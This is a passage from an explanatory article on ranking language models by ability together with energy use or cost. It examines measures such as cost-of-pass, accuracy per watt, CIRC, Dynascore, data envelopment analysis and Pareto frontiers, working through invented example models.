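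Adding 10 to every model's ability raises every score by 10 and doesn't change the ranking. Switching the energy unit to joules also shifts all scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a fifth model doesn't change the scores of the first four, as long as their estimated abilities stay the same. Several published scores lack at least one of these properties.

### Charging per doubling or per watt-hour

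The logarithm treats a cut from 8 to 4 Wh the same as a cut from 0.4 to 0.2 Wh, although the first saves 20 times as much electricity. Someone who pays the electricity bill or has to report emissions may prefer a fixed penalty per watt-hour. With that penalty, A ranks first below 0.05 logits per Wh, B from 0.05 to 0.44, and D above 0.44. B's range is much wider than with the logarithm because B and D differ by only 1.6 Wh.

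The choice between an energy penalty per watt-hour and one per doubling of energy matters even when the evaluator has asked people about energy. The invented informed vote between A and B gave a rate of 0.15 logits per watt-hour, which for that pair equals 0.45 per doubling. The per-watt-hour penalty puts B first, while the per-doubling penalty puts D first. Both penalties give the same gap between A and B, the pair that people voted on, but they score D differently, and nobody compared D with another model.

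### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a score that seems to need no exchange rate:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average to produce a correct answer. At $0.02 per attempt, a correct answer costs $0.05. A stronger model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.11 per correct answer, so the weaker model is cheaper. On a harder task, the success rates might be 2% and 60%. A correct answer would then cost $1.00 with the weaker model and $0.17 with the stronger one.

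If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite, which Erol and colleagues consider the right signal. It does make averages impossible, so they add a human expert. For each problem, they take the cheaper of the model and the estimated fee for hiring someone qualified, then average over the problems. Some of their results, in dollars per problem:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
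|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.000048 | 0.0023 | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
| MATH-500 | 3.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 18.58 | 14.07 | 8.07 | 8.18 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.33 | 14.01 | 2.85 | 2.03 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 costs about 400 times as much as the small Llama model for a sum that both can do. On the AIME competition, o1 costs less than a fifth as much, because a user of the Llama model would have to keep paying the expert. Neither a single accuracy ranking nor a price list would show both differences.

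The researchers also tested majority voting, in which a model answers three or four times and gives its most common answer. This did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six tests. Three votes triple the cost, so they would have to triple the success rate just to break even, which is impossible for a model that is already right 40% of the time. Having the model predict a token budget and keep to it did better, cutting the cost by 67% on a set of school mathematics problems but by only 0.2% on MATH-500.

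As Erol and colleagues argue, the measure has the advantage of being a single figure with a plain economic meaning, and it does not tie the result to one chosen budget. Dollars and success rates also have true zeros, and adding a model to the table does not change the other models' figures.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a correct answer is free. If checking each answer takes $0.50 worth of someone's time, the order on the easier task reverses: the cheap model costs (0.02 + 0.50) / 0.40, or $1.30, per correct answer, and the expensive one costs $0.67. Checking may cost almost nothing for a program that runs its own tests, so the original figures still apply there, but checking legal advice could cost more than running either model.

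Cost-of-pass also sets an exchange rate between ability and cost. Under the Rasch formula, on questions so hard that every model usually fails, an extra logit of ability multiplies the success rate by about 2.72. Doubling the cost therefore lowers cost-of-pass only if ability rises by at least 0.69 logits. On easier questions the required gain is larger, and from a success rate of 50% no gain is enough, because the rate would have to reach 100%.

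A λ of 0.69 is well above the 0.30 at which D takes the lead. If a user counts watt-hours instead of dollars, D has the lowest energy per correct answer on questions of every difficulty. A uses 20 times as much electricity as D and is at most 2.72 times as likely to succeed. Some users may want this strong preference for saving energy, but it isn't obvious from the formula.

### Intelligence per watt

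In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide accuracy by average power. They tested more than 20 open models on about a million questions and chat requests to see how much work laptops and desktops could take over from data centres. On this measure, the best combination of local model and chip improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1, and lower power accounted for the remaining factor of 1.7.

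Average power leaves out how long the model takes. The study's results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same Nvidia B200 chip show the effect of this omission. The last two rows come from dividing the success rates by the published scores.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57.5% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00227 | 0.00275 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.0000871 | 0.0000591 |
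| Implied power | 253 W | 253 W |
| Implied energy per question | 1.8 Wh | 3.3 Wh |

The larger model has the better score per watt but the worse score per joule, because both models draw the same power and the larger one runs for longer. The 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions also draw about 253 W, so on this chip accuracy per watt ranks the four models exactly as accuracy alone would. The per-joule figure is more useful for anyone who cares about electricity use.

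Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the per-watt version because a laptop or phone can get rid of only so much heat, which makes power draw the binding limit for its designer. They also publish per-joule figures and write that relative rankings are the same whichever formula one uses, but their B200 results for the two Qwen models contradict this. The choice of formula also changes the size of the trend. The improvement per joule was 18-fold, largely because newer chips finish sooner.

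Accuracy per joule is the inverse of cost-of-pass, with energy in place of money, so it has the same implied exchange rate. It also rewards guessing on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro, one of the study's four datasets, offers ten options per question. A program that picked at random would be right 10% of the time and use almost no electricity, and no language model could approach its accuracy per joule. An evaluator can prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy for inclusion in the ranking.

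### Dividing by energy when ability has no zero

Applying the same division to abilities estimated from votes gives a meaningless result. The table shows the invented models' abilities divided by their energy use, before and after adding 1 to every ability. Adding 1 to every ability changes no win rate.

| Model | Ability / Wh | (Ability + 1) / Wh |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.85 |
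| C | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| D | 0 | 2.50 |

The first column ranks the models B, A, C, D and the second ranks them D, B, C, A. D goes from last to first because the scale's zero point changed. Dividing Elo points by price would have the same fault, since the usual starting value of about 1,000 is also a convention.

Cost-of-pass and intelligence per watt escape this failure by using success rates. One published score does not. Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, rated 22 open models that write or describe computer code, and proposed two ways of combining accuracy with energy. In the one they call OTER, they first rescale accuracy so that the worst model has 0 and the best has 1. They do the same for energy efficiency, with 1 for the model that uses least. They then fit a falling curve that gives the accuracy to expect at each level of efficiency, and calculate:

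OTER ratio = actual accuracy / expected accuracy

Finally, they cut the range of ratios into five equal bands and award one to five points.

The rescaling gives the least accurate model a zero. StarCoderBase-1B had the lowest accuracy on both of the study's tests, so its ratio is zero and it would get one point even if it used no electricity. If a weaker model were added, every rescaled accuracy would rise, and the ratios would change by different proportions.

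Mehditabar and colleagues designed OTER to address a fair complaint that simple ratios assume twice the energy should bring twice the accuracy. OTER instead uses a curve to estimate that relationship from the data, and the team proves that a model that beats another on both accuracy and energy always gets the higher ratio. The ratings hardly changed when the team varied the method's settings in 358 ways (average rank correlation 0.985), but none of those variations changed the zero point.

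### Scales that the other models set

Min–max scaling, which rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1, causes problems even without any division. Suppose an evaluator rescales ability and energy efficiency for models A to D and averages the two with equal weights. Then somebody submits model E, with an ability of 0.1 logits and energy use of 40 Wh per response.

| Model | Score without E | Score with E |
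|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | – | 0.05 |

Adding E, a very poor model, put A ahead of B. Without E, energy use ranged over 7.6 Wh, and the 6 Wh difference between A and B took up 79% of the scale. With E, the range was 39.6 Wh, and the same difference took up 15%. Equal weights therefore made 1 logit equivalent to 7.6 Wh in the first ranking and 39.6 Wh in the second, though nobody chose either rate.

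A developer whose model is able but wasteful could exploit this by submitting something worse.

The second rating in *Smart but Costly?*, called CIRC, uses the same scaling. It measures how far each model is from an ideal one with full marks for both accuracy and efficiency:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²)

The greatest possible distance from the ideal is √2, or about 1.41. Mehditabar and colleagues divide this range into five bands of equal width. A model within 0.28 of the ideal gets five points, one between 0.28 and 0.57 gets four, and so on. They prefer distance to an average because distance penalises a model that is very poor on one measure, and to a harmonic mean because the harmonic mean penalises such a model too heavily.

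Among models A to D, A is 1.00 from the ideal and gets two points, while B is 0.37 away and gets four. Adding model E reduces A's distance to 0.19 and raises its score to five points, but B still gets four.

To test whether one model could sway the others' ratings, Mehditabar and colleagues removed each of the 22 models in turn and recalculated the ratings. On the code-writing test, the average CIRC rating moved by only 0.024 points, which they take as evidence that the ratings are stable.

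Removing an extreme model can change the ratings more than the average suggests. Most of the 22 removals were of models in the middle of the range, and these change nothing because min–max scaling depends only on the highest and lowest values. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, however, had by far the highest accuracy on that test, and the runner-up's rescaled accuracy was 0.58. Applying the formula to the published figures without Seed-Coder raises the ratings of 10 of the other 21 models by one point each. The extreme case matters most because leaderboards regularly gain new best models.

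The two ratings, OTER and CIRC, can also disagree. On the code-description test, IBM's granite-8b-code-base-4k was the most accurate model and one of the least efficient. It received five points under OTER and two under CIRC. Mehditabar and colleagues explain that high accuracy was rare on this test, so OTER rewards it more. They advise users to choose a method based on their priorities. That is sensible, but users then have to choose how much accuracy counts relative to efficiency without seeing the weighting.

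### CIRC on medical questions

*Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) applied CIRC to 13 open models answering medical questions, each before and after fine-tuning (further training) on such questions. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was the most accurate, at 81.0%, and Gemma-3-270M before fine-tuning was the least accurate, at 24.9%, which is about what guessing would score on four-option questions. These two models' distances from the ideal were 1.000 and 1.001, so both got two points.

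This seems a poor result for a medical task. Qwen3-14B got no credit for efficiency because it used the most energy of the 26 entries, 0.089 kWh for the whole test. If the researchers had included a larger model that used 0.2 kWh and was no more accurate, Qwen3-14B would have received four points.

Sudhi and colleagues acknowledge that min–max scaling is sensitive to outliers. They report that the highest-rated models stayed near the top when they instead used percentiles or z-scores (the number of standard deviations a value is from the average). When they replaced equal weights with 0.7 and 0.3, some models moved but the middle ratings were mostly stable. These checks support the choice of the best compromise models in this group. However, percentiles and z-scores still depend on which models are in the group, so they do not remove the problem.

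The paper's main argument for CIRC is that it rates every model, whereas a Pareto frontier only separates the models on it from the rest. For example, the untuned Qwen3-4B is off the frontier but gets four points, the same as the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was slightly more accurate (69.6% against 68.6%) and used slightly less energy (0.038 kWh against 0.040). The accuracies have margins of error of about 3 percentage points, so the models are close to a tie. It is useful that the equal scores show this, but a table of the two measurements with their margins would show it too.

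### Exchange rates from the submitted models

Facebook and Stanford researchers built Dynaboard, a platform for testing language models (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). It measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, with speed serving partly as a stand-in for energy. To combine the five, it converts each into points of performance, and it at least makes the exchange rates explicit.

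1. Turn every measure into something people want more of. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 GB.
2. Sort the models by performance.
3. For each pair of neighbours in that list, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, ignoring signs.
4. Average these ratios to get the exchange rate.
5. Divide each measure by its exchange rate and add up the results, with a weight of 1/2 for performance and 1/8 for each of the others.

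The Dynascore is the weighted total of ability and the other measures, all converted to logits. To convert energy saved, divide the difference in energy by the difference in ability from one model to the next. For models A to D, this gives 6 / 0.3 = 20, 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and 2.1 / 0.2 = 10.5. The average is 10.5 Wh per logit, so each watt-hour is equivalent to 0.095 logits. With equal weights for ability and energy, B scores higher than A.

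Dynascore passes the first test because it uses only differences in performance, so adding a constant to every ability changes no rank. It fails the second when model E is added. E falls between C and D in ability, 0.1 logits from each, and uses nearly 40 Wh more than either. Adding it replaces the ratio of 10.5 between C and D with two new ones, 375 and 396. The average rises to 198 Wh per logit, so energy barely affects the score and A ranks first.

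The real data have a similar problem. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, RoBERTa and T5 were only 0.54 points apart in performance, but T5 used 4.9 GB more memory, a ratio of 9.1 GB per point. With T5 in the table, the published figures give an average rate of about 2.4 GB per point, so a saved gigabyte is worth about 0.4 points. Without T5, a saved gigabyte is worth about 1.5 points. Removing T5 doesn't change the order of the remaining models under the default weights, but the order might change for a user who gave memory more weight.

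The researchers say that Dynascores change as new models arrive, so anyone quoting one should also give the weights and the other models' scores. They describe the default rates as a starting point for users to adjust. When they shifted weight to speed and memory in the same task, FastText, a much simpler and faster program, overtook T5.

They also show why they rejected the obvious alternative of averaging z-scores. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, T5 scored 67.2 for performance, and a baseline that always gives the same answer scored 32.4. The average z-score still ranked the baseline higher, 0.10 to −0.07, because T5's memory use was so unusual. Dynascore ranked T5 higher, 37.5 to 22.8.

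A deeper problem is that the rates are weak evidence of what trade-offs anyone other than the models' developers would accept. Ma and colleagues borrow the marginal rate of substitution from economics, where it means how much of one good a consumer would give up for a little more of another. Their data contain no consumers, so the rates describe only how the submitted models happen to differ. Ignoring the signs adds to the problem, because B and C then count as a trade-off even though C is worse on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are better when no such pairs occur.

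### Weights from data envelopment analysis

Jegham and colleagues turned their energy estimates into a ranking with data envelopment analysis (DEA). Economists developed this method to compare organisations that turn several inputs into outputs. A model's efficiency is:

weighted output / weighted sum of inputs

In ordinary DEA, each model gets the weights that make it look as efficient as possible, as long as those weights give no model a score above 1. This is lenient, because a model can score 1 even if its weights leave out every input it uses heavily. Jegham and colleagues therefore chose the cross-efficiency version, which also applies each model's weights to all the others and averages the scores each model receives.

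Suppose models P and Q have equal test scores. P uses 2 Wh of energy and 10 ml of water per response, while Q uses 4 Wh and 5 ml. The weights that favor P count only energy, and they give P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0.5. The weights that favor Q count only water, and they give Q a score of 1 and P a score of 0.5. Averaged over both sets of weights, each model scores 0.75. If P's developer then submits an identical copy of P, two of the three sets of weights count only energy, so P's average rises to 0.83 and Q's falls to 0.67.

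Cross-efficiency therefore prevents a model's score from depending only on the weights that favor it, as its users intend, but makes the score depend on which other models are in the table. This dependence is another form of the failure that E caused. Of the 27 models in the final ranking, 12 came from OpenAI and nine from Meta. The arbitrary-zero failure does not arise here because the output is an average of benchmark scores with a real zero, but it would arise with Elo ratings.

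Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini (high) with 0.867. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came last, with 0.060 and 0.058. DeepSeek-V3 used an estimated 1.2 to 2.4 times as much energy as o4-mini, depending on prompt length. That difference seems too small to explain why o4-mini scored about 14 times as high.

The choice of inputs probably explains much of it. Only one of the five, energy per request, measures what the model uses. The other four, which are PUE, the carbon intensity of the electricity, and two figures for water use per kilowatt-hour, describe the data centre and its power supply. For DeepSeek, the researchers used Chinese national averages. These include 1.20 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.30 for OpenAI's host, so any weights that concentrate on that input cut DeepSeek's score by a factor of four before its energy use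 counts. The energy figures already include PUE, so PUE counts twice.

The same inputs can hide large energy savings. Jegham and colleagues assume that the small Llama models run in the same data centres as Claude, so the models have the same PUE, carbon and water figures. Llama 3.2 1B uses an estimated 0.07 Wh for a short prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses 0.84 Wh. If the weights concentrate on any of the other four inputs, this twelvefold difference has no effect and the comparison depends on test scores alone. The researchers report that the Llama models' scores clustered near 0.5 despite their low energy use, and attribute this to weaker reasoning.

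Multiplying the energy used for each response by carbon intensity would give its emissions in grams, and multiplying it by water use per kilowatt-hour would give its water use in litres. An evaluator could then convert both into units of ability at stated exchange rates and subtract them from the ability score. Readers who disagreed with a rate could change it.

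## Ranking by several measures at once

A combined score requires a decision about how much ability should count against energy use, and readers may reasonably disagree about it. An evaluator can avoid that decision by setting a limit on one measure and ranking the models that meet it by the other. The evaluator can also list the models that no other model beats on both measures, or publish a separate ranking for each.

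### Ceilings and floors

Instead of setting a maximum energy or cost, as in the budgets discussed earlier, an evaluator can set a minimum ability and rank the models that reach it by energy, lowest first. The ability scale has no true zero, so the minimum should be relative to a named model. For example, to win at least 60% of its contests with the invented model D, a model needs a lead of at least 0.41 logits. Only A and B qualify, and B ranks first because it uses less energy.

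In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2023) suggest both kinds of rule for retrieval systems, which search a large text collection for passages that answer a query. They ran several systems on rented cloud computers with different hardware and recorded accuracy, average response time and cost. For accuracy, a system earns 100 points on a search if the first correct passage is at the top of its list, 50 if it is second, 33 if third, and none if it is outside the top ten.

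The researchers did not apply the rules to their own results. The table shows which system would rank first under those rules on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, with a limit of 50 milliseconds (ms) per search. ColBERTv2 has three settings, S, M and L, which examine progressively more candidate passages.

| Hardware | Most accurate system within 50 ms | Accuracy | Cost per million searches | Nearest system over the limit |
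|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU | BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | $2.15 | DPR (146 ms) |
| 16 CPUs | BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | $5.38 | ColBERTv2-S (51 ms) |
| 1 GPU and 1 CPU | ColBERTv2-S | 39.4 | $30.46 | ColBERTv2-M (52 ms) |
| 1 GPU and 16 CPUs | ColBERTv2-M | 39.7 | $123.35 | ColBERTv2-L (55 ms) |

Better hardware lets slower but more accurate systems meet the limit, so the top-ranked system changes twice. Gaining the last 1.7 points of accuracy raises the cost from $2.15 to $123.35.

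Hardware also affects which system is cheapest when accuracy must meet a minimum. Among systems that score at least 38, BT-SPLADE-L is the cheapest on one CPU, at $2.15 compared with $9.58 for ColBERTv2-S. With a GPU added, ColBERTv2-S is the cheapest, at $30.46 compared with $35.86 for BT-SPLADE-L.

The main weakness of a threshold is that a tiny difference can decide which systems qualify. ColBERTv2-S misses the 50 ms limit on 16 CPUs by 1 ms. With a limit of 51 ms, a user could run it on the CPUs for $8.19 per million searches and would not need the GPU. An evaluator should show results at several limits, or at least list the systems that narrowly missed.

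Every system also has to run on the same equipment. Santhanam and colleagues found two papers that reported response times of 220 ms and 691 ms for the same system, SPLADEv2-distil. Whether it met a 500 ms limit would depend on which paper's figure was used. The researchers recommend that leaderboards tie each result to a named type of public cloud computer, which anyone can rent to repeat the test.

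### The Pareto frontier

Among the invented models, A is on the Pareto frontier because it is the most able, and D because it uses the least energy. B is also on the frontier because only A is more able, and A uses four times as much energy. C is off the frontier because B dominates it, being more able and using 0.5 Wh less.

The frontier depends only on the order of the models on each measure, so changing the zero of the ability scale or the unit of energy does not affect it. Adding model E, the poor model that disrupted several of the combined scores, also leaves A, B and D on the frontier.

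Any formula that rewards ability and penalises energy will put a model from the frontier first. But some models on the frontier may never come first under a particular formula, whatever it charges for energy. Suppose a new model, F, has an ability of 0.3 and uses 1 Wh. It is on the frontier because only B and A are more able, and both use more energy. With a fixed charge per doubling of energy, F beats D only if the charge is below 0.23 logits and beats B only if it is above 0.40, so it never wins. With a charge per watt-hour, F comes first when the charge is between 0.40 and 0.50 logits. F is also the best choice for anyone who cannot use more than 1 Wh, so ranking by a single formula can hide a useful model that the frontier includes.

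The frontier can also include poor choices. In their tests on medical questions, Sudhi and colleagues found nine of 26 entries on the frontier, but only eight qualify on the figures in their published table, which rounds energy to the nearest 0.001 kWh. The ninth appears to be Qwen3-0.6B before fine-tuning, which answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. Llama 3.2 3B answered 60.9% correctly, and both models are listed at 0.022 kWh. Qwen must therefore have used less energy by under 0.001 kWh, and few users would give up 12 points of accuracy to save so little.

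### How certain a place on the frontier is

If C's true energy use were 1.75 Wh instead of 2.5, B would no longer dominate it and C would join the frontier. An error of that size is quite possible when outsiders have to guess how many requests share a server. An evaluator can find out how much such errors matter by repeating the analysis many times with slightly different data:

1. Draw a new set of votes at random from the original votes, keeping the total the same. Some votes will appear more than once and others not at all. For a benchmark, draw questions instead.
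2. Estimate every model's ability from the new set.
3. Draw an energy figure for every model from within its error range.
4. Find the frontier, and record which models are on it.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and report how often each model was on the frontier.

Suppose each ability estimate has a margin of error of 0.2 logits, and each energy figure could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The table shows the approximate results, first with independent energy errors and then with the same energy error for every model.

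| Model | On the frontier, independent errors | On the frontier, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% |
| B | 100% | 100% |
| C | 20% | under 0.1% |
| D | 100% | 100% |

C's result depends almost entirely on whether the models share the same error. If the evaluator used the wrong PUE for a data centre that hosts all four models, B would still use less energy than C after the correction. But the order could easily be wrong if the evaluator guessed separately how busy each model's servers were. In step 3, the evaluator should therefore draw a value for each shared assumption once per round and apply it to all the models.

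These percentages also separate near misses from poor models, and Sudhi and colleagues used CIRC for this purpose. Suppose a new rival to B has an ability of 0.71 and uses 1.99 Wh. On an ordinary plot, B would drop off the frontier and look like any other dominated model. With independent errors, B would still be on the frontier in about 73% of rounds, so readers could see that it remained a reasonable choice.

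The percentages depend on the error ranges the evaluator chose, which for energy are often rough guesses, so they are not exact probabilities that a model belongs on the true frontier.

### Spending votes where they matter

More votes make the ability estimates more certain, but votes are slow and expensive to collect. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, developed an algorithm called Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE) that directs votes to the models whose place on the frontier is still in doubt. It handles several kinds of ability at once, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and each vote compares two models on one of them.

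The algorithm uses a model's Borda score, which is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a more able model always has a higher Borda score, so the scores give the same frontier as the abilities. VB-EGE then works in phases:

1. Match every undecided model against random opponents on every kind of task, and update its Borda scores.
2. For each undecided model, calculate how clear its status is. If another model seems to dominate it, this is the smallest lead that the other model has on any task. If it seems to be on the frontier, the calculation uses the smallest margin that keeps it there, and also considers whether the algorithm still needs it to rule out other models.
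3. If the clearest case exceeds a safety margin, settle that model's status and return to step 2 with the remaining models.
4. If no case is clear enough, start a new phase with about four times as many votes per model and half the safety margin.

The algorithm stops when only one undecided model remains, and adds that model to the frontier. Models already settled can still serve as opponents, so that a Borda score means the same thing throughout.

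With the usual setting, VB-EGE has at least a 95% chance of finding the exact frontier. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula holds and that there are no exact ties in the comparisons that decide the frontier. Shan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can use far fewer votes in the worst case.

VB-EGE, tested on Arena votes for 35 models and five kinds of task, found a frontier of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok-3) after an average of 87 million votes. A version that kept collecting votes for models it could already have ruled in or out needed 1,436 million.

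Even 87 million votes is far more than any site could collect for this purpose. The Arena data contained only 73,135 usable votes, so the researchers reused each one about 1,200 times on average. The test shows that the algorithm can recover the frontier in the recorded votes, but there may be too few of them to identify the true frontier.

The algorithm needs so many votes because it runs until it has settled every model. By its formulas, settling a difference of 0.8 percentage points in Borda score takes about 1.8 million votes per model on each kind of task, and a difference of 0.4 points takes about 7.3 million. An evaluator willing to call such models tied could stop much sooner.

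How ties are counted also affects the result. In more than a quarter of the votes, voters called the two answers tied or both bad, and the main test left these votes out. When the researchers counted each of them as half a win for both models, a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, joined the frontier.

VB-EGE works only with votes, so its guarantee does not cover a frontier that includes measured energy. But the same idea can save votes when the energy figures are reliable. From lowest to highest energy use, the invented models are D, B, C, A. A model is on the frontier if it is more able than every model before it. D comes first, so it needs no votes. B has to be more able than D, and A and C have to be more able than B. An evaluator could collect most of the votes on these three pairs and few on the other three, such as A against D.

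### A separate ranking for each measure

Some evaluators publish one ranking per measure and leave readers to compare them. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the programs that language models write. It records each correct program's running time, energy use and peak memory. It does not measure the electricity a model uses to write the program.

A model that uses more energy to write a program can still be the better choice if the program uses less energy each time it runs. Suppose a program written by model B uses 15 J per run and model A's version uses 12 J, but A needs 6 Wh (21,600 J) more than B to write it. A's version saves 3 J per run, so it uses less energy overall after 7,200 runs. B is the better choice for a script that someone runs once, but on a busy website A's version could save more than the extra energy used to write it within minutes.

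PerfArena compares two models only on the same problem in the same programming language. The program with the lower reading wins, but if the readings differ by less than the measurement noise, the programs tie. For energy on short problems, that threshold is 3.7%. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins into a separate ranking for each measure. PerfArena doesn't compare a model on problems it fails, and reports its failure rate separately.

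They tested 13 language models in seven programming languages. The table shows some of their results on 99 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. Each percentage is a model's average chance of beating another on a problem that both solved.

| Model | Speed | Energy | Memory | Cost of writing a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 61% | 50% | $0.0109 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 51% | $0.0150 |
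| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 50% | 50% | $0.0118 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 56% | 50% | $0.0049 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 45% | 50% | $0.0009 |
| Grok 4.6 | 39% | 40% | 50% | $0.0156 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote slower programs than GPT-5.6 Sol but did better on energy, a difference that averaging the two rankings would have hidden. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 42 differed significantly on speed, 39 on energy and none on memory, so a ranking of the 13 models by memory is almost entirely noise.

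The number of significant pairs depends on how the researchers resampled the data. Their main test resampled whole problems, because a model that finds an efficient method in one language will often use it in the others. When they treated each combination of problem and language as independent, the number of significant pairs for energy rose from 39 to 52. The choice of what to resample also matters for frontiers. If one visitor casts ten votes on a voting site, the evaluator should resample visitors instead of single votes, or the results will look too certain.

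Rua and colleagues combine the three rankings with a cautious form of Pareto dominance. One model dominates another only if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. On the LeetCode problems, GPT-6 Astra dominated all of the 12 other models except Claude Opus 5.5, which no model dominated.

This rule prevents noise from pushing a model off the frontier, but it also favours models with little data. On a second test of ten longer programs in each language, GLM-5.3 Flash solved only 22 of 70 cases. No model dominated it, because 22 cases were too few to show that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. A leaderboard that uses significance tests should therefore set a minimum number of results for each model.

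The paper goes too far when it describes a dominated model as inferior under any weighting. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. If X is clearly faster than Y but uses slightly more energy, the energy difference might be treated as a tie and X counted as dominating Y, although someone who cared only about energy should choose Y.

### Adding more measures

Adding measures makes it harder for one model to dominate another, so more models tend to end up on the frontier. In one of the datasets that Shan and colleagues used, five of eight models were on the frontier across nine kinds of search task. A frontier that includes most of the models is little help to someone who has to choose one.

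In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) evaluated six open models on accuracy, response time and energy together. The models did five software tasks, including writing code, finding security flaws and interpreting log files. For each task, the study compared a single query, one agent, two agents and a larger team, with two prompt styles and three kinds of computer.

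Across the five tasks, 66 configurations were on the frontiers. Of these, 36 used a single query, 23 used one agent, six used two agents and one used a larger team. Larger teams used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query on average and took 6.07 times as long. They had the highest average accuracy at finding security flaws, while single queries did best on the other four tasks.

These results support trying a simple set-up first, but the count of 66 makes the case look slightly stronger than it is. The configuration that uses the least energy is on the frontier however inaccurate it is, just as D is on the invented models' frontier despite having the lowest ability. Accuracy at parsing logs ranged from 3.4% to 54.3% depending on the prompt, so some configurations that use very little energy may be useless. An evaluator can exclude these by setting a minimum accuracy before finding the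 frontier.

Time and energy were also nearly the same measure, with a correlation of 0.987 on a logarithmic scale, because a computer that draws roughly constant power uses energy in proportion to time. Rua and colleagues found a similar link, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 in their two tests. When two measures agree this closely, small measurement errors account for most of the models that the second one adds to the frontier. The evaluator can list both measures but use only one to find the frontier.

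The link could be much weaker for commercial services, whose speed also depends on how many requests share each GPU.

### What a published table should contain

The table below combines these results for the invented models. The ranges use the same margins of error as before, and the frontier column assumes that the energy errors are independent. The ranks account for the six pairwise comparisons among the four models.

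| Model | Ability (logits) | Possible rank by ability | Energy per response (Wh) | Possible rank by energy | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 1–2 | 8 (5.3–12) | 4 | 98% |
| B | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 1–2 | 2 (1.3–3.0) | 2–3 | 100% |
| C | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 3–4 | 2.5 (1.7–3.8) | 2–3 | 20% |
| D | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 3–4 | 0.4 (0.27–0.6) | 1 | 100% |

A reader can apply a ceiling, a floor or a personal exchange rate to these figures without asking the evaluator for anything else. To interpret them, the reader also needs some notes beside the table:

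- the exact version of each model, its effort setting and the provider that ran it
- where the votes or questions came from, how many each model had, and how the evaluator counted ties
- any adjustment for length or formatting, with the unadjusted abilities alongside
- whether the energy figures are measurements or estimates, and what equipment they include
- the hardware, the number of requests it handled at once, and the average number of tokens per response
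- the price per task and the date of that price
- the carbon intensity behind any emissions figure, and whether it is location-based or market-based

PerfArena records the machine, the energy-measuring tool and the test settings with every reading, and never ranks results from different hardware together. Rua and colleagues also publish the programs and the individual measurements. A leaderboard for language models could likewise release its votes and energy readings, with personal data removed, so that others can recalculate the frontier when a provider changes its servers or a new model comes out.
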